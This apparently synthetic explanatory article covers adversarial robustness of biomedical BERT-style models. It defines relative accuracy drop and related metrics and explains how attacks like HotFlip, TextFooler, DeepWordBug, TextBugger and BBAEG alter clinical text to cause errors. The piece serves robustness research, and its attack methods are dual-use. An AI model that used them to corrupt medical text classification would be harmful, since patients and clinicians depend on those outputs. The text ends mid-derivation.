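# Relative accuracy drop as a measure of adversarial robustness in biomedical language models, and why it matters for clinical text

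## Biomedical language models and adversarial examples

Biomedical language models are programs trained on medical and scientific text for tasks such as finding drug names in a research abstract or checking whether one line of a patient's record follows from another. They score well on standard tests, but small changes of wording can make them fail. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, give the example of a sentence about a child who received epilepsy drugs and a capsule of either placebo or methylphenidate. The altered version contains the misspellings "testting", "recieved", "capsul" and "plaecbo", but a person can still read it easily. BioBERT, a widely used biomedical model, had to label how the sentence relates treatments to diseases. It labeled the misspelled version "none" instead of the correct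 "treatment only".

The relative accuracy drop is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when the test texts are adversarially altered. A model that is right on 80% of the original texts and 60% of the altered ones has a relative drop of 25%.

### How a BERT-style model works

Much of the research on this weakness concerns models based on BERT, a language model from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that turns text into numbers, and the biomedical versions keep almost all of its design.

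A language model like BERT first splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, some of them whole words and some fragments that can be combined into rarer words. Before training, an algorithm builds the vocabulary by starting with single characters and joining pieces into longer ones that are useful for spelling out a given body of text, until it reaches a chosen size. BERT's vocabulary was built from general English text, so it lacks many medical words. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *BioBERT*, show "Immunoglobulin" split into seven pieces (I, mm, uno, g, lo, bul, in). Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, found that BERT's vocabulary includes "insulin" and "diabetes" but not "naloxone", the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, which is split into na, lo, xon,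 e.

A misspelled word no longer matches its usual entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into other fragments, which the model may rarely have processed in that combination. Moradi and Samwald suggest this may be why misspellings reduced their models' performance more than synonyms did.

Each piece then gets a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. The model adds to it a vector for the piece's position and another for which of two input sentences it belongs to. Twelve layers rework these vectors in turn. Roughly, if h_j is the vector of piece j, a layer computes the new vector of piece i as

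new h_i = Σ_j a_ij · f(h_j)

where f is a learned transformation and the weights a_ij, known as attention, depend on the vectors themselves. The sum runs over every piece in the text, to the left and to the right, so the vector for "cold" can come out differently in "cold symptoms" and "cold water". It also means that a change to one word reaches the vectors of all the others.

BERT's base model has about 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, which pre-training sets. The training program picks 15% of the pieces of text at random, and the model has to predict them from the rest. The program replaces 80% of the picked pieces with a mask marker and 10% with a random piece, and leaves 10% unchanged. It doesn't mask them all because the marker never appears when people later use the model. BERT also learns to tell whether one sentence really followed another in the source text. Neither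 task needs human labels, so BERT could train on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 0.8 billion words of books.

A pre-trained model is of little use for a specific task until someone fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning adds one output layer and continues training on labelled examples of a single task, adjusting all the parameters. To sort texts into K classes, the new layer converts the final vector of a marker placed at the start of every text into K scores. To find entities, it does the same for the vector of each piece of the text separately. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pre-training. Lee and colleagues spent up to 23 days on eight graphics processors pre-training BioBERT, and less than an hour on one processor fine-tuning it for question answering. Because each task needs its own fine-tuning, a robustness figure for "BioBERT" always describes one fine-tuned copy on one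 task.

### The biomedical versions

Six models appear often in this literature. They share BERT's general design and differ mainly in their training text.

| Model | Starting point | Biomedical training text |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts (4.5 billion words); some versions also full articles (13.5 billion words) |
| SciBERT | From scratch | 1.14 million scientific papers, 82% biomedical and 18% computer science |
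| BioMed-RoBERTa | RoBERTa, a BERT variant trained longer on more text | 2.7 million scientific papers |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | BioBERT | About 2 million clinical notes from MIMIC-III |
| BlueBERT | BERT | PubMed abstracts (about 4 billion words); one version also MIMIC-III notes |
| PubMedBERT | From scratch | 14 million PubMed abstracts (about 3 billion words) |

PubMed is the US National Library of Medicine's public database of biomedical abstracts. MIMIC-III is a collection of hospital records that, according to *Hurtful Words* (2020), covers about 38,600 adults and 7,900 newborns in intensive care at one hospital between 2001 and 2012. The clinical notes used to train Bio-ClinicalBERT therefore all come from a single hospital. *Cascade Neural Ensemble for Identifying Scientifically Sound Articles* (2020) describes the make-up of SciBERT's training text. Gu and colleagues at Microsoft developed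 PubMedBERT, which is now called BiomedBERT.

Lee and colleagues describe BioBERT version 1.1 as trained on PubMed abstracts alone, but Moradi and Samwald, who tested that version, describe its training text as abstracts plus full articles. This discrepancy needs to be resolved before anyone can explain BioBERT's robustness by the amount of its training text.

The starting point matters because a model that continues from BERT also keeps BERT's vocabulary. BioBERT, BlueBERT and Bio-ClinicalBERT all split "naloxone" into fragments as BERT does, while PubMedBERT keeps the word whole. Gu and colleagues, who built PubMedBERT, argue that a vocabulary of fragments wastes part of a model's capacity. On unaltered text, PubMedBERT had an F1 score (explained below) of 85.6 for finding diseases in one standard dataset, against 84.7 for BioBERT and 81.4 for plain BERT, but BioBERT led on another disease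 dataset by 89.1 to 87.8. Gu and colleagues also found that a model pre-trained on clinical notes did about as poorly as plain BERT on several tasks drawn from research literature, which suggests that clinical notes and research abstracts are hardly one domain.

### Tasks and datasets

In entity recognition, the model marks every mention of, say, a disease by tagging each word as the beginning of a mention, inside a mention, or outside one. In "developed renal failure", the correct tags are outside, beginning, inside.

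In inference, the model gets two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one test item, the first sentence describes an electrocardiogram finding and a heart scan, the second says the patient is having a particular kind of heart attack, and the correct answer is that the second follows. In sentence similarity, the model gives a number for how close two sentences are in meaning. Sentence classification here means labeling each sentence of an abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. In question answering, the model gets a research question and an abstract and answers yes, no or maybe.

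| Dataset | Task | Contents | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | Entity recognition | 1,500 PubMed abstracts with chemicals and diseases marked | F1 |
| NCBI-Disease | Entity recognition | 793 PubMed abstracts with 6,892 disease mentions | F1 |
| MedNLI | Inference | About 14,000 pairs of clinical sentences | Accuracy |
| MedSTS | Sentence similarity | 1,068 sentence pairs from the Mayo Clinic, rated from 0 to 5 | Pearson correlation |
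| PubMed-RCT | Sentence classification | 200,000 PubMed abstracts | Micro-averaged F1 |
| PubMedQA | Question answering | Research questions with PubMed abstracts | Accuracy |

Two details affect how well results from one paper apply to another. Bio-ClinicalBERT may have an advantage on MedNLI because its training notes and MedNLI's sentences both come from the MIMIC records. For PubMedQA, Gu and colleagues used 450 questions for training and 500 for testing, whereas Moradi and Samwald used 8,000 and 1,000, so scores from the two papers are not comparable, even for the same model.

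### The scores

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. It works for inference and for yes/no/maybe questions. It is not very informative for entity recognition, because most words lie outside any entity. If one word in ten belongs to a disease name, a program that marks nothing still labels about 90% of the words correctly.

Researchers therefore count mentions instead. Precision is the share of the model's marked mentions that are correct, and recall is the share of the true mentions that it found. F1 combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

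F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, Elvas and Carvalho (2026) ran a test on 20 Portuguese clinical reports in which a specialist had marked 149 entities. One model marked 302, of which about 97 were correct, giving a precision of 32% (97/302), a recall of 65% (97/149) and an F1 of 43%. These scores allow partial overlap between the model's mention and the specialist's. When both ends of the mention had to match exactly, F1 for the same output fell to 30%. Scores from before and after an alteration to the text are therefore comparable only if the matching rule stays the same.

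Micro-averaged F1, the usual score for PubMed-RCT, pools the counts over all classes before applying the F1 formula. It equals accuracy when every sentence has exactly one true label and one predicted label.

Similarity ratings need a different measure, since a prediction of 4.4 for a true 4.5 is hardly an error. Pearson correlation asks whether the model's ratings x rise and fall in line with the human ratings y:

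r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. Shifting all of a model's ratings by the same amount does not change the correlation. In one of Moradi and Samwald's examples, misspellings lowered BioBERT's rating of a sentence pair to 3, while the human rating was 4.5. If every pair in the test set had lost the same 1.5 points, the correlation would have stayed the same. A stable Pearson score under altered text is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a stable accuracy.

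### Adversarial examples and ordinary noise

An adversarial example, in the strict sense, is found by a search that starts from a text x the model F labels correctly, so that F(x) = y. An attack program generates altered versions of x and discards those that break its rules for preserving meaning, such as a minimum similarity between the old word and the new one. It submits the rest to the model until it finds one, x_adv, for which F(x_adv) ≠ y.

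Ordinary typing errors, such as a nurse writing "warafrin" for "warfarin", do not depend on the software that later processes the note. Accuracy under random noise estimates a model's average performance on text with a given amount of noise. Accuracy under an adversarial search is closer to the worst case, because the search keeps the changes that cause errors. The search should therefore produce a larger drop from the same number of edits, so interpreting any reported drop fairly requires knowing which procedure produced it.

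Researchers in the field don't always use "adversarial example" in this strict sense. In *On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, Araujo, Carvallo and colleagues (2020) swapped neighbouring letters, replaced letters with adjacent ones on the keyboard, and exchanged medical terms for synonyms. They did the same on more datasets in *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021). They call the results adversarial examples, although they made the changes without consulting any model. By the stricter definition, the misspelled sets are noise, and the noise is very dense, with keyboard errors in 36% of the words and symbols in the BC5CDR test set. They acknowledge in the 2020 paper that misspellings are unusual in medical sources. "Perturbation" is the neutral term for any change to a test text, whether or not it was found by searching for a model's errors.

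Preserving the meaning is also harder in medicine than it looks. One of Moradi and Samwald's successful attacks replaced "acute" with "severe" in the statement about the heart attack, and BioBERT no longer labelled the statement as following from the test results. The words are close in everyday English, but to a doctor "acute" describes a sudden onset and "severe" describes how bad something is, so it is debatable whether BioBERT's new answer was wrong.

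### Where these models are still in use

BERT-style models are encoders, which turn text into vectors that an added layer uses to predict a label. Generative models such as GPT are decoders, which produce text piece by piece. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that encoders are usually used to classify text and decoders to write it. Generative models are now often used for classification too, so it is unclear whether the robustness of encoders still matters in practice.

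The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) uses biomedical language models to assign subject headings to the articles in MEDLINE, the core of PubMed. According to NLM (2024), its automatic system, MTIX, averages the predictions of two fine-tuned BiomedBERT models and one network of another type, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 72% against earlier human indexing. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of records still need human curation. Biomedical language models are also widely used in research. Elvas and Carvalho reviewed 47 studies from 2022 to 2025, most of them on entity recognition, and found BERT variants in 83% and GPT models in 55%.

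Speed and cost explain part of this. *Clinical temporal relation extraction with long-context transformers*, published in August 2026, reports that Bio-ClinicalBERT and BioBERT take around 7 milliseconds per text on a single graphics processor. On the 20 Portuguese reports, a clinical encoder finished in 79 seconds on an ordinary laptop and reached an F1 of 43%, while four small Llama models took between half an hour and two hours and reached 12% at best. The comparison favours the encoder, which was trained for the task, while the Llama models had only instructions and two examples. The same review cites a fine-tuned Llama model that beat BioBERT at recognising biomedical entities.

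Large generative models have done better than fine-tuned BERT-style models at making predictions from whole clinical notes. In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models use the first day's notes to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital, and scored them by how often a patient who died received a higher estimate than one who survived. DeepSeek-R1, with no task-specific training, reached 90.8% and GPT-5 89.8%. The best fine-tuned BERT-style model reached 88.0%, even though its pre-training text had included notes from the same hospital collection.

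## How the altered test texts are made

Researchers make altered test texts either by searching for changes that cause one model to make errors or by applying a fixed rule without running any model. Either way, the drop in accuracy means little unless the altered text has the same correct answer as the original.

### Searching for a model's errors

An adversarial search proposes changes, discards those that break a constraint, and tries the rest on the model. A goal function, as Moradi and Samwald call it, then determines whether the attack has succeeded. They used only untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand.

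Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, write the condition for success as

G(F, x_adv) = 1 and C_i(x, x_adv) = 1 for every i

where G is the goal function, F is the model, and each C_i is a constraint that an altered text either passes or fails. They propose four kinds of constraint: the altered text should keep its meaning, stay grammatical, differ from the original in few characters, and raise no suspicion in a reader. They illustrate this with a line of Shakespeare. Changing "summer's day" to "winter's day" leaves the line grammatical but changes its meaning. Adding "gonna" keeps the meaning but looks suspicious, because Shakespeare never used that word. Few attacks enforce all four.

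Trying every combination of changes is impractical. With 50 possible replacements for each word, a 20-word sentence has about 10^34 versions. Attack programs therefore usually start by ranking the words. A common method deletes each word w in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label y falls:

importance(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

The program then changes the highest-ranked words first. At each step it keeps the change that lowers the model's confidence most, and it stops when the model's answer changes or no words remain.

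Much of the loss in accuracy comes from the ranking, which determines which words are replaced. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) used an attack called TextFooler to reduce BERT's accuracy on movie reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, a relative drop of 87%. When the program replaced the same share of words with the same kind of synonym but picked the words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%, a relative drop of 21%.

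### Test sets altered in advance

Araujo and colleagues gave every model the same altered texts. Their program uses spaCy, a text-processing library, to find the medical words in each sentence, then puts one typo into each of those words. Swapping letters turns "heart valve prosthesis" into "herat vavle protshesis", and keyboard errors turn it into "hea5t valce prosth3sis". The method protects the meaning only by limiting each word to one typo.

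The synonyms for diseases and chemicals come from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a large database that links medical terms for the same concept. The program looks up each name and substitutes the most similar or related term, or leaves the name unchanged if it finds none. Sometimes one word becomes several, and in the 2021 study Araujo and colleagues adjusted the correct tags to match. Synonyms changed far fewer words than typos did. In the BC5CDR test set, replacing chemicals affected 6.5% of the words and symbols and replacing diseases affected 9.9%, while exchanging letters affected 33%. Other researchers have since used similar substitutions to test classifiers of publication type and large generative models.

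A fixed test set makes it easier to compare models because they all get the same texts, whereas in an attack each model gets texts tailored to its weaknesses. To test whether such texts also work on other models, Jin and colleagues took movie reviews that TextFooler had altered until BERT got them wrong, and gave them to two older kinds of neural network. Those networks still labelled 84% and 85% of them correctly. On short inference problems, the figures for two other networks were 58% and 55%. So reusing the adversarial examples found against one model as a general test will make that model look weaker than the others.

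### Attacks that misspell words

DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced, is a black-box attack. It needs only the model's output scores. It ranks words by one of four measures. The simplest replaces a word with a marker for "unknown" and records the change in the score. Two others suit networks that read a text in order:

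head score(x_i) = F(x_1 … x_i) − F(x_1 … x_(i−1))

tail score(x_i) = F(x_i … x_n) − F(x_(i+1) … x_n)

The head score measures what a word adds to the text before it, and the tail score what it adds to the text after it. The fourth measure is a weighted sum of these two. The program then misspells the top-ranked words by swapping two letters or by substituting, deleting or inserting one. It makes a fixed number of edits without checking whether the model's answer has changed.

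DeepWordBug uses only that limit on edits to preserve a text's meaning, and the limit can be loose. Gao and colleagues allowed 30 edits in their main experiments, which meant misspelling about 16% of the words in emails averaging 190 words. Their news items averaged only 41 words, so most of the words in a typical item could contain an error.

Gao and colleagues tested a network that takes whole words as input on eight general-language datasets. Misspelling the words selected by the tail score caused an average relative accuracy drop of 68%, while misspelling random words caused a 7% drop. The network treated every misspelling as the same unknown word. BERT-style models split a misspelled word into fragments, so the particular misspelling may matter more for them.

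HotFlip is a white-box attack, which means that it uses the model's internal parameters. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, start from the loss J, a number that is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They calculate the gradient of the loss, which describes how fast it would change if each part of the input changed slightly. If a text has the letter a at some position, the estimated effect of replacing it with b is

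change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where x_a and x_b are the inputs that represent the two letters at that position. One pass through the network and one pass back give this estimate for every letter at every position, so the program doesn't have to test each replacement separately. To combine several changes, it keeps the ten most promising sets at each step and extends them. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to switch the predicted topic from world news to science and technology.

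HotFlip accepts a misspelling only if the result is not a real word, since a real word could change the meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues let it change up to 10% of the characters in a text, but on average it needed to change about 4%.

They also adapted HotFlip to replace whole words, with stricter rules. The old and new words must have similar vectors and the same part of speech. The program may not replace very common words such as "the", or swap one form of a word for another. Under these rules it found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly. Word-replacement attacks with much higher reported success generally allow more replacements or apply looser rules.

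TextBugger has both a white-box and a black-box version. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, rank words by gradients in the white-box version. In the black-box version they first find the sentences that contribute most to the model's answer, then rank the words in them by deletion. For each important word, the program tries five changes:

- It inserts a space inside the word.
- It deletes a letter, but not the first or last.
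- It swaps two neighbouring letters, again sparing the first and last.
- It replaces a letter with a similar-looking character or a keyboard neighbour, such as "o" with "0".
- It replaces the word with one of the five words whose vectors are closest.

The program keeps whichever change lowers the model's confidence most. It ends the attempt if the whole text's similarity to the original falls below a set threshold.

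Reports disagree on how much text TextBugger changes. Li and colleagues report that their white-box attacks altered about 10% of the words in online comments. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which introduces a competing attack, puts the average at more than 59% and calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate. A spelling checker can also undo many of the misspellings. Against Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial text classifiers, TextBugger succeeded on every movie review Li and colleagues tried, but its success rate fell to 32% and 21%, respectively, after a spelling checker corrected the texts. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements.

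### Replacing words with synonyms

TextFooler is a black-box attack that replaces only whole words. It ranks the words in a text by how much deleting each one changes the tested model's output, and sets aside common words. For the top-ranked word, it takes up to 50 candidate synonyms, which are the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that word's vector (1 means the two point in the same direction). The vectors were trained to move synonyms together and antonyms apart. TextFooler discards candidates with a different part of speech and puts each remaining one into the sentence. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then scores how similar the new sentence is to the original. If several candidates change the tested model's answer, TextFooler keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the tested model's confidence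 most and moves on to the next word.

Moradi and Samwald changed two of these components for biomedical text. They took synonyms from GloVe word vectors trained on biomedical articles, and they replaced the sentence encoder with a BioBERT model trained to rate similarity. Both changes make the attack better suited to medical vocabulary, but they may also weaken its safeguards. GloVe training places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and has no step that separates antonyms. Words with different meanings, such as "acute" and "severe", can easily end up as neighbours because both describe illnesses. BioBERT's similarity ratings are also doubtful, since BioBERT is one of the models the experiment was meant to test for reliability on altered text.

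### BBAEG

Mondal (2021) designed BBAEG (Biomedical BERT-based Adversarial Example Generation) specifically to attack biomedical text classifiers. Attacks that replace one word at a time do badly with names such as "colorectal adenoma", where the whole phrase needs a synonym, so BBAEG treats medical names separately from other words. It is a black-box attack, but it needs the model's output probabilities as well as its final answer.

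The program first marks the drugs and diseases in a text and links them to entries in two reference databases, DrugBank for drugs and MeSH for diseases. It then ranks all the words by how much deleting each one affects the model's output. Finally, it works through three stages, moving to the next only if the previous one failed to change the model's answer.

The first stage replaces drug and disease names with synonyms from the databases. For any other word, the program masks it and uses an ordinary BERT model to predict replacements. It takes BERT's ten most likely words and keeps those that have the same part of speech and give a sentence with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to the original. The second stage scrambles two characters in a word or adds symbols to its beginning or end. The third writes numbers out as words, so "Covid19" becomes "Covid nineteen". If several versions succeed,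 the program returns the one most similar to the original.

Mondal tested BBAEG on two datasets, one of sentences from medical case reports and one of tweets. In both, the model decides whether a text mentions an adverse drug event, meaning harm from a medicine. The table gives clean accuracy, after-attack accuracy and the relative drop calculated from them. HAN is an older type of network, and ClinicalBERT is a different model from Bio-ClinicalBERT.

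| Model | Tweets: clean → after attack | Relative drop | Case reports: clean → after attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 80% → 36% | 55% | 83% → 31% | 63% |
| BERT | 83% → 44% | 47% | 85% → 54% | 36% |
| RoBERTa | 82% → 57% | 30% | 86% → 70% | 19% |
| SciBERT | 85% → 38% | 55% | 88% → 50% | 43% |
| BioBERT | 86% → 37% | 57% | 87% → 45% | 48% |
| ClinicalBERT | 81% → 46% | 43% | 81% → 50% | 38% |

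BBAEG altered between 5% and 23% of the words. Mondal compared it with TextFooler and with BAE, an attack that relies on BERT's predictions for masked words but does not use medical synonyms. BBAEG reduced accuracy more than either in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. TextFooler did slightly better against HAN on tweets.

BioBERT and SciBERT lost more accuracy than plain BERT. Mondal suggests that they are more sensitive to small changes because their pre-training text included the vocabulary of these datasets. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and ClinicalBERT, which was also trained on medical text, lost about as much accuracy as plain BERT.

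When Mondal ran parts of the attack separately, replacing words with medical synonyms lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points on average, slightly less than the drop of about 38 points from scrambling characters.

### Whether the meaning survives

Moradi and Samwald publish four adversarial examples that misled BioBERT, and say that all four preserve the original meaning. Two contain only misspellings. One is the sentence about the child with epilepsy, and the other is a pair of sentences about a patient who denies "shotrness of breath" and "diffculty braething". Readers can easily recover the original wording, so BioBERT's new answers are clearly errors.

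The third example replaces words in a sentence from a research abstract. "The best strategy to protect individuals" against meningococcal disease becomes "the best approach to preserve people" against meningococcal illness. The new sentence is awkward, but its role in the abstract is the same. BioBERT changed the sentence's label from background to methods, which also looks like an error.

The fourth is the statement in which "acute" became "severe". It concerns a STEMI, a heart attack that shows up as a raised "ST" segment on an electrocardiogram. The program also changed "ST elevation", the standard name of the finding, to "ST increase". BioBERT classified a severe STEMI as neither following from the test results nor contradicting them. This answer is defensible because the results don't show how severe the heart attack was. Moradi and Samwald still count it as an error, and they report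 no check by human readers that would show how common such cases are.

Databases of medical terms don't fully solve this problem. In one of Araujo and colleagues' examples, "treated with warfarin" becomes "treated with potassium warfarin", which names one particular salt of the anticoagulant. Other replacements turn "morphine" into "morphine sulfate", "alpha-tocopherol" into the broader "vitamin E", and "arrhythmia" into "heart conduction disorder", although not every irregular heartbeat comes from a conduction problem. The program searched for similar or related terms and did not require an exact match.

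Whether this matters depends on the task. Araujo and colleagues mostly tested entity recognition, where the model only has to mark chemicals and diseases. "Potassium warfarin" is still a chemical, so a model that misses it has made a mistake. In a system that extracts prescriptions, the same replacement would change the correct answer.

BBAEG's published examples have similar weaknesses. BBAEG replaces "schizophrenia" with "dementia praecox", a historical name that a modern clinical note would rarely contain, and "pulmonary eosinophilia" with "Loeffler syndrome", which is one form of that condition. These are still closer in meaning to the original terms than BAE's replacements in the same sentence, where BAE changed "clozapine", an antipsychotic drug, to "hydrochloride".

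Several researchers have asked people to label altered texts. In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), 378 participants judged film and service reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. The table compares the study's results for two of the attacks with checks by the attacks' designers.

| Attack | Judges | Task | Originals labelled correctly | Altered texts labelled correctly | Source |
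|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (letters) | At least three crowd workers per text | News topic | 87.5% | 85.7% | Ebrahimi and colleagues |
| TextBugger | 297 crowd workers | Sentiment and toxicity | 95.5% | 94.9% | Li and colleagues |
| TextFooler | 378 participants | Sentiment | 88.8% | 85.9% | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
| BAE | 378 participants | Sentiment | 88.8% | 55.4% | Dyrmishi and colleagues |
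| TextFooler | Two biomedical experts | Adverse drug events, case reports | Not given | 78% | Mondal |
| BAE | Two biomedical experts | Adverse drug events, case reports | Not given | 84% | Mondal |
| BBAEG | Two biomedical experts | Adverse drug events, case reports | Not given | 90% | Mondal |

Misspellings hardly affected human readers, but word replacements gave mixed results. Participants labelled BAE's altered reviews hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. BERT predicts a masked word based on what fits the sentence, and "terrible" fits a film review as well as "wonderful" does. BAE did much better with Mondal's experts, possibly because its replacements less often affect whether a sentence reports harm from a drug. Across all nine attacks, participants gave 28% of the altered reviews a different label from the original, but they also mislabelled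 11% of the unaltered reviews.

An altered text can also change in meaning while its original label stays correct. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether TextFooler's changes preserved a passage's meaning, and the average rating was 3.28, on a scale where 4 means "agree". In one example, TextFooler changed the description of a film from a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

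Jin and colleagues had reported better results for TextFooler, with judges rating most altered sentences as similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most words.

Changing words is more likely to alter the correct answer in inference problems than in sentiment classification. In Jin and colleagues' own test, human labels for original and altered texts agreed in 92% of movie reviews but only 85% of inference problems. They acknowledge that replacing "kid" with "girl" can change the correct answer, because a sentence about a running kid doesn't imply that a girl is running. Clinical inference has the same difficulty, and the checks in the table did not cover it.

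### How invalid examples inflate the drop

An altered text is invalid as a test item if its correct answer has changed. The attack program still compares the model's answer with the old label, so it counts a correct answer to the new text as an error. Attacks make this problem worse because they search for edits that change the model's answer, and changing the text's meaning is one of the easiest ways to do that.

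Mondal's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. On the case reports, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 85% to 59%, a relative drop of 31%. The experts disagreed with the original label in 22% of the altered sentences they checked. There are only two labels, so if the experts were right, BERT's new answer was correct in those cases. Not counting those cases as errors reduces the absolute drop from 26 points to about 20, and the relative drop to 24%. For BBAEG, where the experts disagreed in 10% of cases, the same correction reduces the relative drop from 36% to 33%. The correction may be too large, because Mondal doesn't report how often the experts disagreed with the labels of unaltered sentences.

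One remedy is to tighten the constraints. Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until human judges generally agreed that the meaning was the same, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The lower figure may understate the model's weakness, because an automatic threshold also removes good synonyms, so some of the excluded changes probably preserved the meaning.

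Stricter constraints also make attacks easier to compare. TextFooler had appeared stronger than an earlier attack that evolves altered texts over many generations. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, the earlier attack's search method was more successful. A larger accuracy drop in one paper than in another can therefore come from looser constraints alone.

A similarity threshold is probably not enough for medical text, because changing a single qualifier such as "acute" can change the correct answer while barely affecting the similarity score. Experts' ratings of BBAEG suggest that drawing synonyms from medical databases helps. It is more reliable to have clinicians label a sample of the altered texts, mixed with unaltered texts as a control, without seeing the original labels. Researchers can then remove the invalid texts, or at least report their number alongside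 the accuracy drop.

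## How relative accuracy drop is calculated

The relative drop, D, compares a model's accuracy on the original test set with its accuracy on the altered one:

D = (A_clean − A_attack) / A_clean

Relative accuracy drop is D = (A_clean − A_attack) / A_clean, where A_clean is the clean accuracy and A_attack is the after-attack accuracy. The numerator is the absolute drop, in percentage points. Some papers write the same formula as D = 1 − A_attack / A_clean.

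In a typical example from Moradi and Samwald, a fine-tuned BioBERT labelled 85.6% of the original MedNLI test pairs correctly, but only 64.0% after HotFlip introduced misspellings. The absolute drop is 85.6 − 64.0 = 21.6 points, and the relative drop is 21.6 / 85.6 = 25.2%. The test set has 1,422 pairs, so the number of correct answers fell by about a quarter, from about 1,217 to about 910.

Absolute and relative drops are easy to confuse because papers often print both with a percent sign. Moradi and Samwald report every decline in "absolute percent", meaning percentage points, so readers have to calculate the relative drop themselves. Readers also need to know which version of an attack produced a figure. When HotFlip replaced whole words instead of letters, BioBERT scored 65.6% on the same task, a relative drop of 23.4%.

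### Performance drop rate and other names

Many papers call this quantity the performance drop rate, or PDR. The name comes from PromptBench, a benchmark for generative models that its developers later renamed. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, wanted to compare attacks across 13 datasets that used different scores and on which models started from different levels. They argued that absolute drops might not be comparable in that situation, and defined

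PDR = 1 − Σ M(altered) / Σ M(original)

where M is the model's score on one item and each sum runs over the whole dataset. For classification, M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing both sums by the number of items gives the two accuracies, so PDR is then the same as D. For reading comprehension M is F1, and for translation it is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

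Zhu and colleagues altered the instruction, such as a request to classify a review as positive or negative, and left the reviews unchanged. One misspelled instruction affects every item in a dataset, whereas HotFlip misspells each item separately. A PDR from their benchmark therefore measures how sensitive a model is to the wording of a request, and gives little information about how typing errors in a patient's notes would affect it.

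Recent papers use the name PDR for drops caused by altering instructions, input texts or images. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, altered instructions and found an average PDR of 0.192 for a Llama 3 model and 0.059 for Flan-T5, meaning the models lost about 19% and 6% of their correct answers. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defense without Adversarial Defense*, used PDR for attacks on the input texts, and *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) uses it for altered images.

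The sign convention also varies between papers. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports the percentage change from baseline accuracy, so a loss is negative. For example, GPT-5-nano's result under random prompt changes is −6.87%, which is a D of 6.87%. *FailureSensorIQ* (2025), a test of knowledge about industrial sensors, also uses the initials PDR, but for a "Performance Drop Ratio" that is negative when performance falls.

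In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) cite Zhu and colleagues for PDR but invert the fraction, putting the original score on top. Their formula gives a negative value for a drop in performance, yet they describe higher values as greater sensitivity, so it is probably a misprint. They also calculate the ratio for each item and then average. When each answer is either right or wrong, this fails because the formula divides by zero whenever the score in the denominator is zero, so the ratio has to use totals for the whole test set.

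*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) uses a chance-corrected variant, the share of above-chance performance that a model retains. MedNLI has three labels, so chance accuracy is about 33.3%. The table shows the results of four of these formulas for BioBERT's fall from 85.6% to 64.0%.

| Source of the formula | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1 − altered / original | 0.252 |
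| *Prompt PerturbAItions* | Percentage change from baseline | −25.2% |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, as printed | 1 − original / altered | −0.34 |
| *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* | Share of above-chance accuracy retained | 58.7% |

### The link to attack success rate

Attack success rate and PDR are equal in the usual kind of adversarial test, although *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) lists them as separate measures of robustness.

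Suppose a test set has N items and the model gets A_clean × N of them right. The attack program works only on these items and makes the model get a share s of them wrong, so s is the attack success rate. The program skips the other items, which still count as wrong. The model now has A_clean × N × (1 − s) correct answers, and dividing by N gives

A_attack = A_clean × (1 − s)

Substituting this into the formula for the relative drop gives

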